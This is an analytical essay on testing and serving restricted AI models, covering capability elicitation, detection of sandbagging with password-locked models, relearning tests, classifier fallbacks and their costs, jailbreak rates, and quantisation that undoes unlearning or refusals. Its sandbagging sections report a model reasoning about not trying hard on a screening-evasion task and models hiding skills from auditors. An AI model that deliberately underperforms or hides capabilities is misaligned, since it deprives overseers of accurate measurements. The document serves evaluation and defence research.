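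More time and better tools remove practical obstacles. On ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled file and documentation, Mythos 5 passed 84% of the hidden checks after one working session and 93% after five. The software that connects a model to its tools can also affect the score. Anthropic switched to a different program for one coding benchmark because the old one had 2.7 times as many timeouts. Encouragement made less difference. On ExploitBench, which divides a browser attack into 16 steps, Mythos 5 completed an average of 10.44 steps, and 10.75 when the testers told it to keep trying each time it stopped early.

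Tools can also change what a test measures. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them. Some of that gain may come from information the model found online rather than learned in training. The score with tools is more relevant to misuse, since users have the same tools, but the score without them better indicates whether data filtering or unlearning has worked.

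Test results also depend on the testers' skill. Chemists with more expertise got more out of Mythos 5 when they tested it. And prompting can't show whether a capability is in the weights if the model consistently refuses or a classifier blocks the request. If a tester gets no exploit from Fable 5, that result applies to the whole deployed system and doesn't show whether the underlying model could produce one.

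### Testing without refusals

A developer can rule out ordinary refusals by testing a helpful-only model. Anthropic used one in its automated tests on known biological weapons because the finished Mythos 5 tended to refuse some tasks. But a model that doesn't refuse can still withhold a capability by deliberately underperforming. Taylor, Black and colleagues warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that training against explicit refusals might produce hidden underperformance instead.

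The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 showed some signs of sandbagging. Anthropic sampled 2,440 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only version, and had an older model score each one for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort. Researchers read the nine transcripts that scored above a low threshold. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but decided to do the task properly. In two, it had to design DNA fragments that would evade safety screening, and it said in its reasoning that it intended not to try too hard at the evasion. In the last, a model declined to use a trick that would have made a program look faster than it was, which is closer to honesty than to sandbagging.

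Anthropic could not tell whether the two half-hearted answers were worse, because better evasion makes it harder to meet the task's other goal. It concluded that this hesitation probably had no significant effect on its findings, partly because some of the most important evidence came from tasks that are not harmful in themselves. That seems reasonable for eight transcripts out of 1,700. But the check works best when a model writes down its hesitation, which models do not always do. Anthropic translated the activations of an early version of Mythos 5.1 into text and found cases where the model seemed to treat a situation as a test without mentioning it. A similar review of 800 transcripts from Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging that would have affected the results, but it has the same weakness.

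Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to refusal. On one long virology task, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 scored 0.77, slightly below the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. The earlier Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic thinks the score dropped because the model gave shorter answers that left out small steps the graders gave credit for, not because it was less capable. Anthropic could have tested this by asking the model to include every step.

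A helpful-only model also differs slightly from the model the public uses. Anthropic's helpful-only model was an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5. The company expected the snapshot and the public model to have similar dangerous capabilities but did not compare them directly.

### Models trained to hide a skill

A model might underperform on a test ("sandbagging") to avoid the safeguards that a high score would bring, or because a developer trained it to look harmless. An unlearning method that only suppresses knowledge can accidentally have the same effect. To find out which tests can detect sandbagging, researchers build models with a hidden skill that the researchers can reveal at will.

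*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) explains the standard recipe. The researchers collect answers to the same problems from a strong model and a weak one, and fine-tune a model on both:

- problem → the weak model's answer
- password + problem + password → the strong model's answer

The default password was an innocuous-looking sentence saying that the problem was special and needed careful reading. In 80% of the weak examples, the researchers used a wrong password, such as a remark about catching a swordfish, so the model had to learn which sentence was the real password. A model locked this way on Lisp would write beginner-level Lisp until someone typed the right sentence. Because the password restores the skill, researchers know the model has it and can check whether a test finds it without the password.

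Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, turned this into a contest between a red team and a blue team. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them, both based on the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to underperform unless given a password. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one test. The other three models were not trained to underperform, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. The blue team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the models had been trained.

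In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes meant to detect deception. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models, so it classified only one of the five models correctly. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed, but its final score was two out of five, lower than the three it would have scored by calling every model honest.

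Reading transcripts failed largely because the sandbaggers' mistakes looked natural. The red team had trained them to imitate a real weaker model, including the probabilities it assigned to possible next tokens. Models that had only learned to follow an instruction to do badly were easier to catch. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, reading transcripts and prompting the models mostly worked, though one sandbagger went undetected. Probes worked better than transcripts and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger on many tests, but double negatives caused false positives.

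Fine-tuning gave the clearest result. Taylor and colleagues found that training each sandbagging model on one correct answer to a question from the same test restored its full performance. A single answer is too little to teach a subject, so the models must already have had the skill. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so the blue team could not rely on it to tell the two groups apart.

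That is a serious problem for an investigator who wants to know whether a model or its developer has been deceptive, but it matters much less to someone who only wants to know whether a capability is absent. If a single example brings out a skill, the model already had it, whether or not anyone had hidden it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on correct examples before measuring their capabilities, as a precaution against sandbagging.

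This advice is harder to follow for the capabilities that matter most. Training the sandbagging models on tests where they were not underperforming did not reveal the hidden capability, and neither did training them not to refuse. Testers therefore need correct answers to the kind of task they are testing. The blue team got its answers from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than the ones it was examining. Testers of the most capable model available have no stronger model to supply answers, and for some weapons-related tasks, writing down a correct answer would be dangerous.

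A model that chose to sandbag might also behave differently from a password-locked one, either by revealing the sandbagging in its written reasoning or by resisting the training. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock, and that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate how often each method would succeed.

### Relearning and the model that never knew

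If a few examples do not restore the skill, a relearning test can measure how much training is needed to restore it. The tester retrains the model on the subject, measures its score at intervals and compares the results with those of a model that never trained on the subject.

Suppose three models all score zero on Lisp and are then retrained on example Lisp programs until they match the original, unrestricted model. With invented numbers, a model trained to refuse Lisp requests might need one program, a model that had supposedly unlearned Lisp might need 2,000, and a model that had never seen Lisp might need 100,000. The gap between the last two would show that the unlearned model had kept much of what it knew. Without the model that had never seen Lisp, a tester could not tell whether 2,000 programs was a lot or a little.

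The retraining material must not give away the answers to the test, so Deeb and Roger retrained on some facts and tested on unrelated ones. The tester should also try several training settings and keep the one that works best, because a bad setting can make any model seem resistant to relearning. Even then, as Rosati and colleagues object, a developer can change how fast a model relearns without changing what it knows. Slow relearning is good evidence that a capability is absent, but fast relearning from material that does not contain the answers is stronger evidence that it is present.

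The comparison model is the expensive part, because for one of the largest models it would require a second pretraining run, identical except that the data left out the subject. A tester could compare two small models instead, but the effect of filtering grew with model size in several experiments, so the result might not apply to the larger model. Developers of commercial models will usually have to rely on brief fine-tuning, which leaves more uncertainty about what capability remains.

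### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a natural experiment

Anthropic's test results allow a different comparison that needs no retraining. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so the safeguards must be withholding whatever only Mythos 5 can do. Opus 4.8's results show roughly what users get instead. This comparison can show that a capability is withheld but not that it is absent, because Mythos 5 might still be able to do a task it failed if given a better prompt or some fine-tuning.

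The difference was very large for writing exploits. Mythos 5 had a success rate of 88.4% on the Firefox test, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The older model often gained control of one of the processor's registers, an important intermediate step, but rarely turned this into a full exploit, so it mainly lacked the last part of the skill.

How much a classifier withholds depends on which model answers the flagged requests. Among the later models, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98.0% of Firefox trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%, according to Anthropic. Fable 5.1 still passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. If it passed them to Opus 5 instead, the classifier would withhold much less, because Opus 5 succeeded in about half of those trials.

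Fable 5 has no Firefox score because Anthropic inferred that it would nearly match Opus 4.8. The best published evidence for this is the ExploitBench result mentioned earlier. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 Fable 5 runs, on average after 27 turns out of a maximum of 300.

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, from triggering a crash to running the attacker's own code, but Anthropic does not report how many steps Fable 5 had completed before a run was flagged. With an average of 27 turns, up to 27% of the flagged runs could have lasted 100 turns or more, although the true share was probably much lower.

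It is also unclear how well Opus 4.8 would do if it took over from there. On its own, it completed an average of 5.56 of the 16 steps, about half as many as Mythos 5. A run that began with 27 turns of the stronger model's work might score between the two. An attacker could also take that work to another model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic could answer most of these questions by letting the whole Fable system, including the fallback, finish its runs and publishing the scores.

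Fable 5 should do about as well as Mythos 5 on tests that have little to do with security or biology. The last column of the table shows how much of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 remains in Fable 5.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of the lead that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (fixing real software) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (an easier version) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% | 93% |
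| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 30% |

Terminal-Bench is the exception, although it tests ordinary technical work. ProgramBench might have been another, but Anthropic gave no separate score for Fable 5 because the classifiers block the test's main task, rebuilding a program from its compiled file.

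### Why Fable 5 lost more than expected

In 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials, a safeguard intervened and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Suppose that these trials were a random sample and that Opus 4.8 did as well on them as it does on the whole test. Fable 5's expected score would then be a weighted average of the other two:

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 69.6 + 17.3 ≈ 86.9

Fable 5 actually scored 84.3. The safeguards apparently cost it 3.7 points, more than three times the 1.1 points that simple mixing predicts. If they had no effect on the trials that they did not interrupt, the whole loss came from the 20.9% that fell back. In those trials, Fable 5 must have scored lower than Mythos 5 would have by

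3.7 / 0.209 ≈ 17.7 points

Opus 4.8 trails Mythos 5 by only 5.3 points on the test as a whole, so something made the flagged trials worse.

One likely reason is that the classifiers target work related to hacking, where Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is especially large, rather than flagging tasks at random. The two models would have to differ more than usual on the flagged tasks. Greater difficulty alone would not be enough, because Mythos 5 would also do worse on harder tasks. For this to explain the entire loss, about 70% of Mythos 5's lead (3.7 of the 5.3 points) would have to come from the flagged fifth of the trials. That share is high, but possible given the Firefox results.

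The handover itself may also hurt performance, because Opus 4.8 takes over a half-finished job, with files and a plan it did not make, and may have less time to finish. Its own safeguards might also have blocked some of the same tasks.

Chance could explain some or all of the difference too. The test has 89 tasks, and Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 each attempted every task five times. If Fable 5 did the same and all the trials were independent, the 2.6-point shortfall from the predicted score would have a standard error of about 2.1 points. The true error is probably smaller because all three models attempted the same tasks, but a shortfall this large would not be very surprising even if simple mixing were correct. Fable 5's 1.6-point lead over Opus 4.8 is no more certain.

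Results for individual tasks would help separate these explanations. If Opus 4.8 did just as badly on the flagged tasks when it worked alone from the start, the choice of tasks would be responsible. If it did much better alone, the handover would be the more likely cause.

The gap was larger for the next pair on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the test, where Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score, so the 5.1-point gap is about twice its own standard error and probably real. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 scored 45% and 42% on this version. The gap may have grown between generations, but an increase of roughly 2 points is too small to be sure.

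Anthropic did not report how often Fable 5.1 fell back on this test, so the same calculation is not possible. It can be run in reverse, though. Opus 5, which takes over biology requests, scored 52.3%. If every fallback had gone to Opus 5 and simple mixing were correct, the share of trials that fell back would have been

(60.9 − 55.8) / (60.9 − 52.3) ≈ 59%

The true share of trials that fell back was probably lower than 59%. Cybersecurity requests went to Opus 4.8, which presumably would have scored lower than Opus 5, so fewer fallbacks could have produced the same loss. The test also includes computational biology, which may have triggered more fallbacks than ordinary programming would. But such a high figure suggests that, as with Fable 5, each fallback lowered the score by more than the average difference between the models. Outsiders could repeat the calculation for Fable 5.2 and Mythos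 5.2 using three scores and the share of trials that fell back.

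## How serving costs affect restrictions

The safeguards that lowered Fable 5's score on Terminal-Bench also cost Anthropic money each time someone uses the model. Providers pay for data filtering and refusal training mostly before release, and a short refusal takes less computation than a full answer. A classifier, however, adds to the cost of every request, and nearly all requests are harmless.

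A provider that uses a classifier pays to screen each request and to check the suspicious ones more carefully. When it blocks a request, it has already paid for any work the main model did, and it may pay for a fallback answer too. It also has to handle complaints, and it loses sales if customers leave.

### Why screening has two stages

As an illustration, suppose that an answer from the main model costs 1, a full classifier costs 0.25 per request and a probe costs 0.001. Running the classifier on everything adds 0.25 to each request. If the probe checks everything and escalates 5% of traffic to the classifier, screening costs

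0.001 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0135

More than 90% of that comes from the escalated requests. The provider could raise the probe's threshold and escalate only 1%, but this would save just 0.01 per request and let more attacks through. A provider therefore has much less financial reason to weaken a two-stage system than to drop a classifier that raises its costs by 25%.

An added cost of about a quarter is realistic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first classifiers of this kind, one for requests and one for answers. A version that covered chemical weapons added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Classifiers built with the same methods refused about 1.74% of traffic when the rules also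 covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier prototype had refused about 44%, too much for a usable product.

Attackers then learned to make answers look harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap with an "exchange" classifier that reads the request and the answer together. The new classifier halved the rate of serious jailbreaks but cost 50% more to run than the old pair.

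To bring the cost down, Anthropic first had a model about a third the size of the main classifier screen everything and pass on roughly 10%. If the main classifier costs 1 per request, this arrangement costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The small model accounts for 77% of the total, so it was the obvious part to replace. A probe needs almost no compute by comparison. For Gemma 3 27B, a probe on every layer would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Anthropic's probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, which brings the total to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure. The measured saving was also about eightfold.

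The table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| Design | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
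| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cheapest design also had the best record against attacks, probably because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. But the last figure is based on a single serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. If the final design had been only as robust as the one before it, testers would have had a nearly even chance of finding no more than one. The result is good evidence that the cheaper design is not much less robust than the previous one, but weak evidence that it is more robust.

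Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* overstates the fall in refusals by describing it as an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% came from a different test. In the newer comparison, the first-generation design refused 0.073%, so the drop was about a third. The 0.05% is also the share of all traffic that the system flagged during a month-long background trial, and some of those requests may have been harmful.

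Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a model that is cheaper to run, because the classifier would cost the same. These refusal rates don't apply to Fable 5, whose classifiers cover more subjects and have a much wider safety margin.

### How compression can undo a restriction

Providers also save money by compressing the model itself. In quantisation, they store each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and fewer chips. A simple version rounds each weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

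Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

*N* is the number of bits, and max|w| is the largest weight in the group. If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8 bits. If unlearning changed a weight from 30 to 33, the 4-bit version would store both numbers as 25, and the change would disappear. The 8-bit version would store them as about 29.7 and 32.8, so most of the change would survive.

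Compression can undo unlearning because developers usually change the weights very little, to protect the model's other abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, made models unlearn BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and then compressed them. With unlearning methods designed to preserve other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before compression and 83% after 4-bit compression, without any retraining or attack. Compression to 8 bits made little difference.

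In a December 2026 reply, *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, Yuan and Yuan trace much of this recovery to a fault in the unlearning software. They found that two widely used programs store weights in a 16-bit format that is too coarse to record the tiny steps of unlearning. Suppose that a weight can only be 1.00 or 1.01. If a training step adds 0.001, the result is rounded back to 1.00, however many times the step is repeated. As a result, 83% to 95% of the weights never changed. The format is finer near zero, so only very small weights changed, and those are the ones that some 4-bit formats round to the same value.

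Yuan and Yuan changed only the rounding, so that it goes up or down at random. In the example, the weight would move to 1.01 one time in ten. In models whose unlearning stopped early, 4-bit compression raised the score for reproducing the forgotten news text by 24.9 points with the original rounding and by 2.1 points with random rounding. Random rounding also strengthens the effect of unlearning, which can damage other abilities unless the developer adjusts the size of the steps. Some crude forms of compression still brought back part of the text.

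Both papers mainly test recall of particular texts rather than dangerous skills. On questions about cyberattacks, Yuan and Yuan's unlearned model scored 34.0% before 4-bit compression and 33.4% after. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its unlearning method also still suppressed hazardous knowledge at 4 and 8 bits. *DurableUn* (2026) found a large recovery of forgotten content at 4 bits, but the unlearning was stored in a separate adapter, and merging the adapter into the model changed the result. Compression therefore seems a smaller threat to the unlearning of weapons knowledge than the 83% figure suggests, and deliberate retraining remains a larger threat.

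Compression can also change a model's refusals. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) reviews findings that compressed models can lose safety training while ordinary measures of text quality look fine. But *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression sometimes makes a model refuse more.

Compressing the cache, where a model keeps intermediate results for text it has already read, causes some of the clearest failures. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) describes a test in which a Qwen model's refusal rate fell from 63.2% to zero with a 4-bit cache, while no sign of the problem appeared in its speed or other operating figures. Llama-3.1 kept nearly all its refusals even at 3 bits. At 2 bits, Yi-9B largely lost the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. It complied with many unsafe requests it had previously refused, and its refusal rate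 on safe requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%.

A provider can catch these failures by repeating its safety tests on the compressed version that customers use. It should probably retest its probes too, since compression changes the activations they read. A developer that publishes its weights has less control, because users choose how to compress them.

### Worse answers that have nothing to do with safety

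Other cost-saving measures make answers worse without weakening or adding any restriction. These measures depend on how hard the request looks, how much the customer has used the service, or which product or server handles the request, whereas a safety restriction usually depends on the request's subject.

| Cause of a worse answer | What triggers it | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Safety fallback | The subject | Fable 5 passes exploit requests to Opus 4.8 |
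| Automatic routing | How much reasoning the request seems to need | ChatGPT chooses between a quick model and a reasoning model |
| Less reasoning effort | A default setting | Claude Code in March 2026 |
| Substitute after a quota | The number of messages sent | ChatGPT switches to a "mini" model |
| Infrastructure fault | The server or software involved | Claude in August and September 2025 |

ChatGPT can automatically move a request from GPT-5.5 Instant to the slower GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI lets administrators of business accounts send those requests instead to Thinking mini, which uses no credits. An employee with a hard question may therefore get a smaller model because an administrator chose to save credits.

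Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus and Go plans could send 160 GPT-5.5 messages every three hours before a mini model took over. OpenAI said limits for free users varied with several factors, including system conditions and abuse prevention, so a free user who reached the limit early could not tell whether the service was busy or a safety measure had been applied. Collab365's *OpenAI swaps hidden fallback model in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI upgraded the fallback model on July 6, 2026. Users could not select this model, and heavy users had noticed answers getting worse without warning. Limits on the newer GPT-6 Astra work differently in OpenAI's Work and Codex products. OpenAI tells customers who run out to wait, use a saved reset or continue with credits, and switching models does not restore a shared allowance.

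On August 5, 2025, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* puts the share of affected Sonnet 4 requests at 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same servers, so some people got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. A second fault put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, and a third sometimes made the system discard the most probable next token.

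Many users suspected that Anthropic was cutting quality to save money, and Willison (2025) noted that the company's incident notice addressed this accusation directly. Anthropic insisted in a later report that it will "never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load". The report's detailed account of the faults supports this denial, although one fault did involve saving computation. The system found the most probable tokens with a fast approximation that sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic replaced it with an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

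The Claude Code complaints of 2026 resulted from a more deliberate change. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and had used up customers' allowances more slowly. Anthropic announced the change inside the product and reversed it on April 7 after complaints.

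Two other changes worsened Claude's performance. On March 26, Anthropic tried to reduce the cost of resuming old sessions by clearing the model's earlier reasoning once. A bug cleared it on every turn, so Claude lost its record of why it had made earlier edits. The bug also stopped the caching that lowers the cost of long sessions, which probably explains why some customers used up their allowances faster. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered scores on one test by 3%. It removed the instruction on April 20.

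Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* repeats that the company never intentionally degrades its models. This is accurate if "model" means the weights, since developers who used the API directly were unaffected. But customers judge the whole product, and Anthropic intentionally traded some of its quality for speed when it lowered the effort setting.

Users can mistake any of these changes for a restriction because the result looks the same. Even Anthropic's engineers took weeks to explain the 2025 faults, because their standard tests missed them, privacy rules limited which conversations they could read, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Customers have less information than the engineers did, and may also suspect a restriction if they know that Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard that weakened some answers.

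Sometimes a provider tightens a model's safeguards and caps its use at the same time. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, it had a stricter classifier, and subscribers could use it for only half of their weekly allowance. Alberto's *Fable is Back* discusses both changes and concludes that the cap could only mean Anthropic lacked the computing power. That is a reasonable guess about the cap, but it doesn't explain why the classifier blocked more code. It also doesn't establish some critics' broader claim that Anthropic withheld Mythos to save computing power.

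A user can make a rough check by trying a harmless task of similar difficulty on an unrelated subject. If the model's answers to that task have also become worse, a restriction on the original subject is probably not the cause.

### Who gains from a fallback

Anthropic may have a financial incentive to use safety fallbacks, depending on how the customer pays. Opus 4.8, the weaker model that answers in place of Fable 5, is presumably cheaper to run, since Anthropic planned to charge twice as much for Fable 5. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee whichever model answers, so Anthropic keeps the saving. A developer who pays by the token is charged the Opus rate for the fallback answer, so Anthropic saves on running costs but also loses revenue.

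Even with subscribers, losing customers can easily wipe out the saving. Suppose a fallback answer costs half as much to produce as an answer from the main model. A thousand fallbacks then save the cost of 500 main-model answers. If they drive away even one customer who would have earned the provider more than that, the provider is worse off. Someone who runs a coding agent all day could easily be such a customer.

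The risk is highest for people whose work often triggers the classifiers. One programmer, writing on the blog rentierdigital, logged 42 requests to Fable 5 over four days and counted 69% as rerouted to Opus 4.8. The work included a security audit and repairs to a login system, so the figure can't be generalized to the average user, but it shows that a customer can pay for one model and mostly get another even if fallbacks are rare overall.

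Anthropic has behaved as if keeping customers matters more to it than serving cheaper answers. It retrained its classifiers to reduce fallbacks in both biology and cybersecurity, and it gives up revenue to make switching models cheaper for customers. When a conversation moves to a new model, that model normally has to process the whole conversation again and store it in a cache, for which the customer pays 1.25 or 2 times the ordinary input price. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic charged for this text as if Opus 4.8 had already cached it, at a tenth of the ordinary price (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the customer paid the equivalent of 10,000 tokens instead of at least 125,000.

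Customers can exert this pressure only if they notice the switch. A provider that replaced the model without telling them could keep the saving with less risk of losing them, so customers have a commercial reason to want fallbacks labelled.

Costs and capacity can still affect how broadly a restriction applies. After a fallback through the API, Anthropic's system may send later messages in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. This saves the developer from paying for repeated blocks, but harmless follow-up questions may also go to the weaker model. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets a refusal, so whether a request is answered could depend on how busy the system is, even when the safety rules haven't changed.

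### Paying for a refusal

At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model had produced any output. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* now lists three categories in which customers pay for the input even if they get no output: biology, frontier AI development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Blocks for cybersecurity and other harms are still free if they come before any output. If a block in any category comes partway through an answer, customers pay for the input and the output so far. They also pay extra for a fallback answer.

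Anthropic says it charges for refused requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Automated attacks depend on many failed attempts, which are free if refusals are free. Someone who sends 50,000 variations of a prompt will now pay for all of them, while a customer whose request is blocked by mistake pays only for that request. The charge won't stop a well-funded attacker, but Anthropic will no longer subsidize failed attempts.

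As of September 2026, Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests only in categories with few false positives, to limit the cost to innocent customers. This is less reassuring in biology, where the block is deliberately broad. When Fable stops a legitimate drug researcher, the classifier may be working as intended. If Anthropic measures false positives against its own policy, that block doesn't count as one, and the researcher pays for it.

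Charging for refusals also gives a provider a small reason to tolerate them. Anthropic's rule partly offsets this, because the company has to keep false positives low in a category to justify charging for refusals there. Its choice of categories suggests that it does not yet consider the cybersecurity classifiers accurate enough to charge for, so attackers can still test them for free if the block comes before the first word of the answer.

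## How marketing interests affect restrictions

Serving costs give a provider reasons to tighten or loosen a restriction, and marketing gives it reasons to describe that restriction selectively. A provider benefits when its product seems powerful, safe or unrestricted, but no single version of the product is best in all three respects.

Suppose a provider sells the public a model that won't write Lisp and sells vetted customers a version that will. It could advertise the vetted version's score on a Lisp test, the public version's success at blocking Lisp, and a low rate of interruptions averaged over customers, most of whom never write Lisp. Every figure would be accurate, but no customer would get all of those benefits.

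A provider that wants to seem powerful has reason to publish its best results and leave out false alarms and failed attempts. One that wants to seem safe may overstate how well its safeguards hold up and say little about the harmless requests they block. A company that markets its model as unrestricted may not mention the restrictions that remain. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release makes a company look powerful and careful, and most people can't check the claim because they can't use the model.

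### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing possible misuse such as automated disinformation. It published larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Anthropic made a similar announcement on April 7, 2026, saying that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans and had already found thousands of serious ones. It gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The list price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

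Anthropic soon proposed adding about 70 organisations, but the White House objected, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). On June 2, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

A week later, anyone could buy Fable 5, a newer model of the same class, for $10 and $50 per million tokens. Anthropic advertised this as less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* points out that Anthropic didn't mention that this was twice the price of Opus 4.8, the comparison most existing customers would need.

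### Danger, scarce compute or publicity

Anthropic said it restricted the model because it was dangerous, and that defenders needed time to fix their software and its staff needed time to build safeguards. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, finds this credible because a company that gives up so much revenue must have a good reason. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* calls the decision "evidence of seriousness", but criticizes Anthropic for showing the public only the model's best results. Anthropic reported that security contractors had agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but not how often the model had reported flaws that didn't exist.

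In Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, the analyst Ben Thompson suggested further reasons for keeping Mythos from the public. Anthropic was already short of computing power, and flat-fee subscribers would have made the shortage worse. Restricting access also made it harder for competitors to copy the model by training on its answers, which helped Anthropic keep its prices up. Thompson still supported giving defenders a head start.

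If Thompson is right about the shortage, Romero's argument is weaker. A company that can't serve all its customers loses little revenue by withholding one model, because it can use the same chips to sell another. But Anthropic also offered $100 million of free use, enough for 800 billion tokens of output at list price. It would be odd to give away that much if the main aim was to save computing power.

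OpenAI had an obvious interest in the compute explanation and repeated it in a note to investors. In the note, OpenAI cited Thompson and argued that "compute is now a product constraint", according to The Edge Singapore. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4.

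In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus favours publicity as the explanation. He calls the pattern "scare, hype, release" and notes that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, now run Anthropic. He adds that the company's valuation rose after the April announcement. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. These facts show that Anthropic had a motive and benefited, but they would be equally true if the danger was real.

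These explanations can all be partly right. To judge which mattered most, one can ask what each would lead us to expect.

| Main reason | What outside tests should find | What the public should get later |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | An unusual ability to attack software | A version that withholds this ability |
| Scarce compute | Nothing in particular | The full model, once it is cheap enough to run |
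| Publicity | Less than Anthropic claimed | The full model, once attention fades |

### What outside tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview soon after the announcement. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

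AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Mythos version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before.

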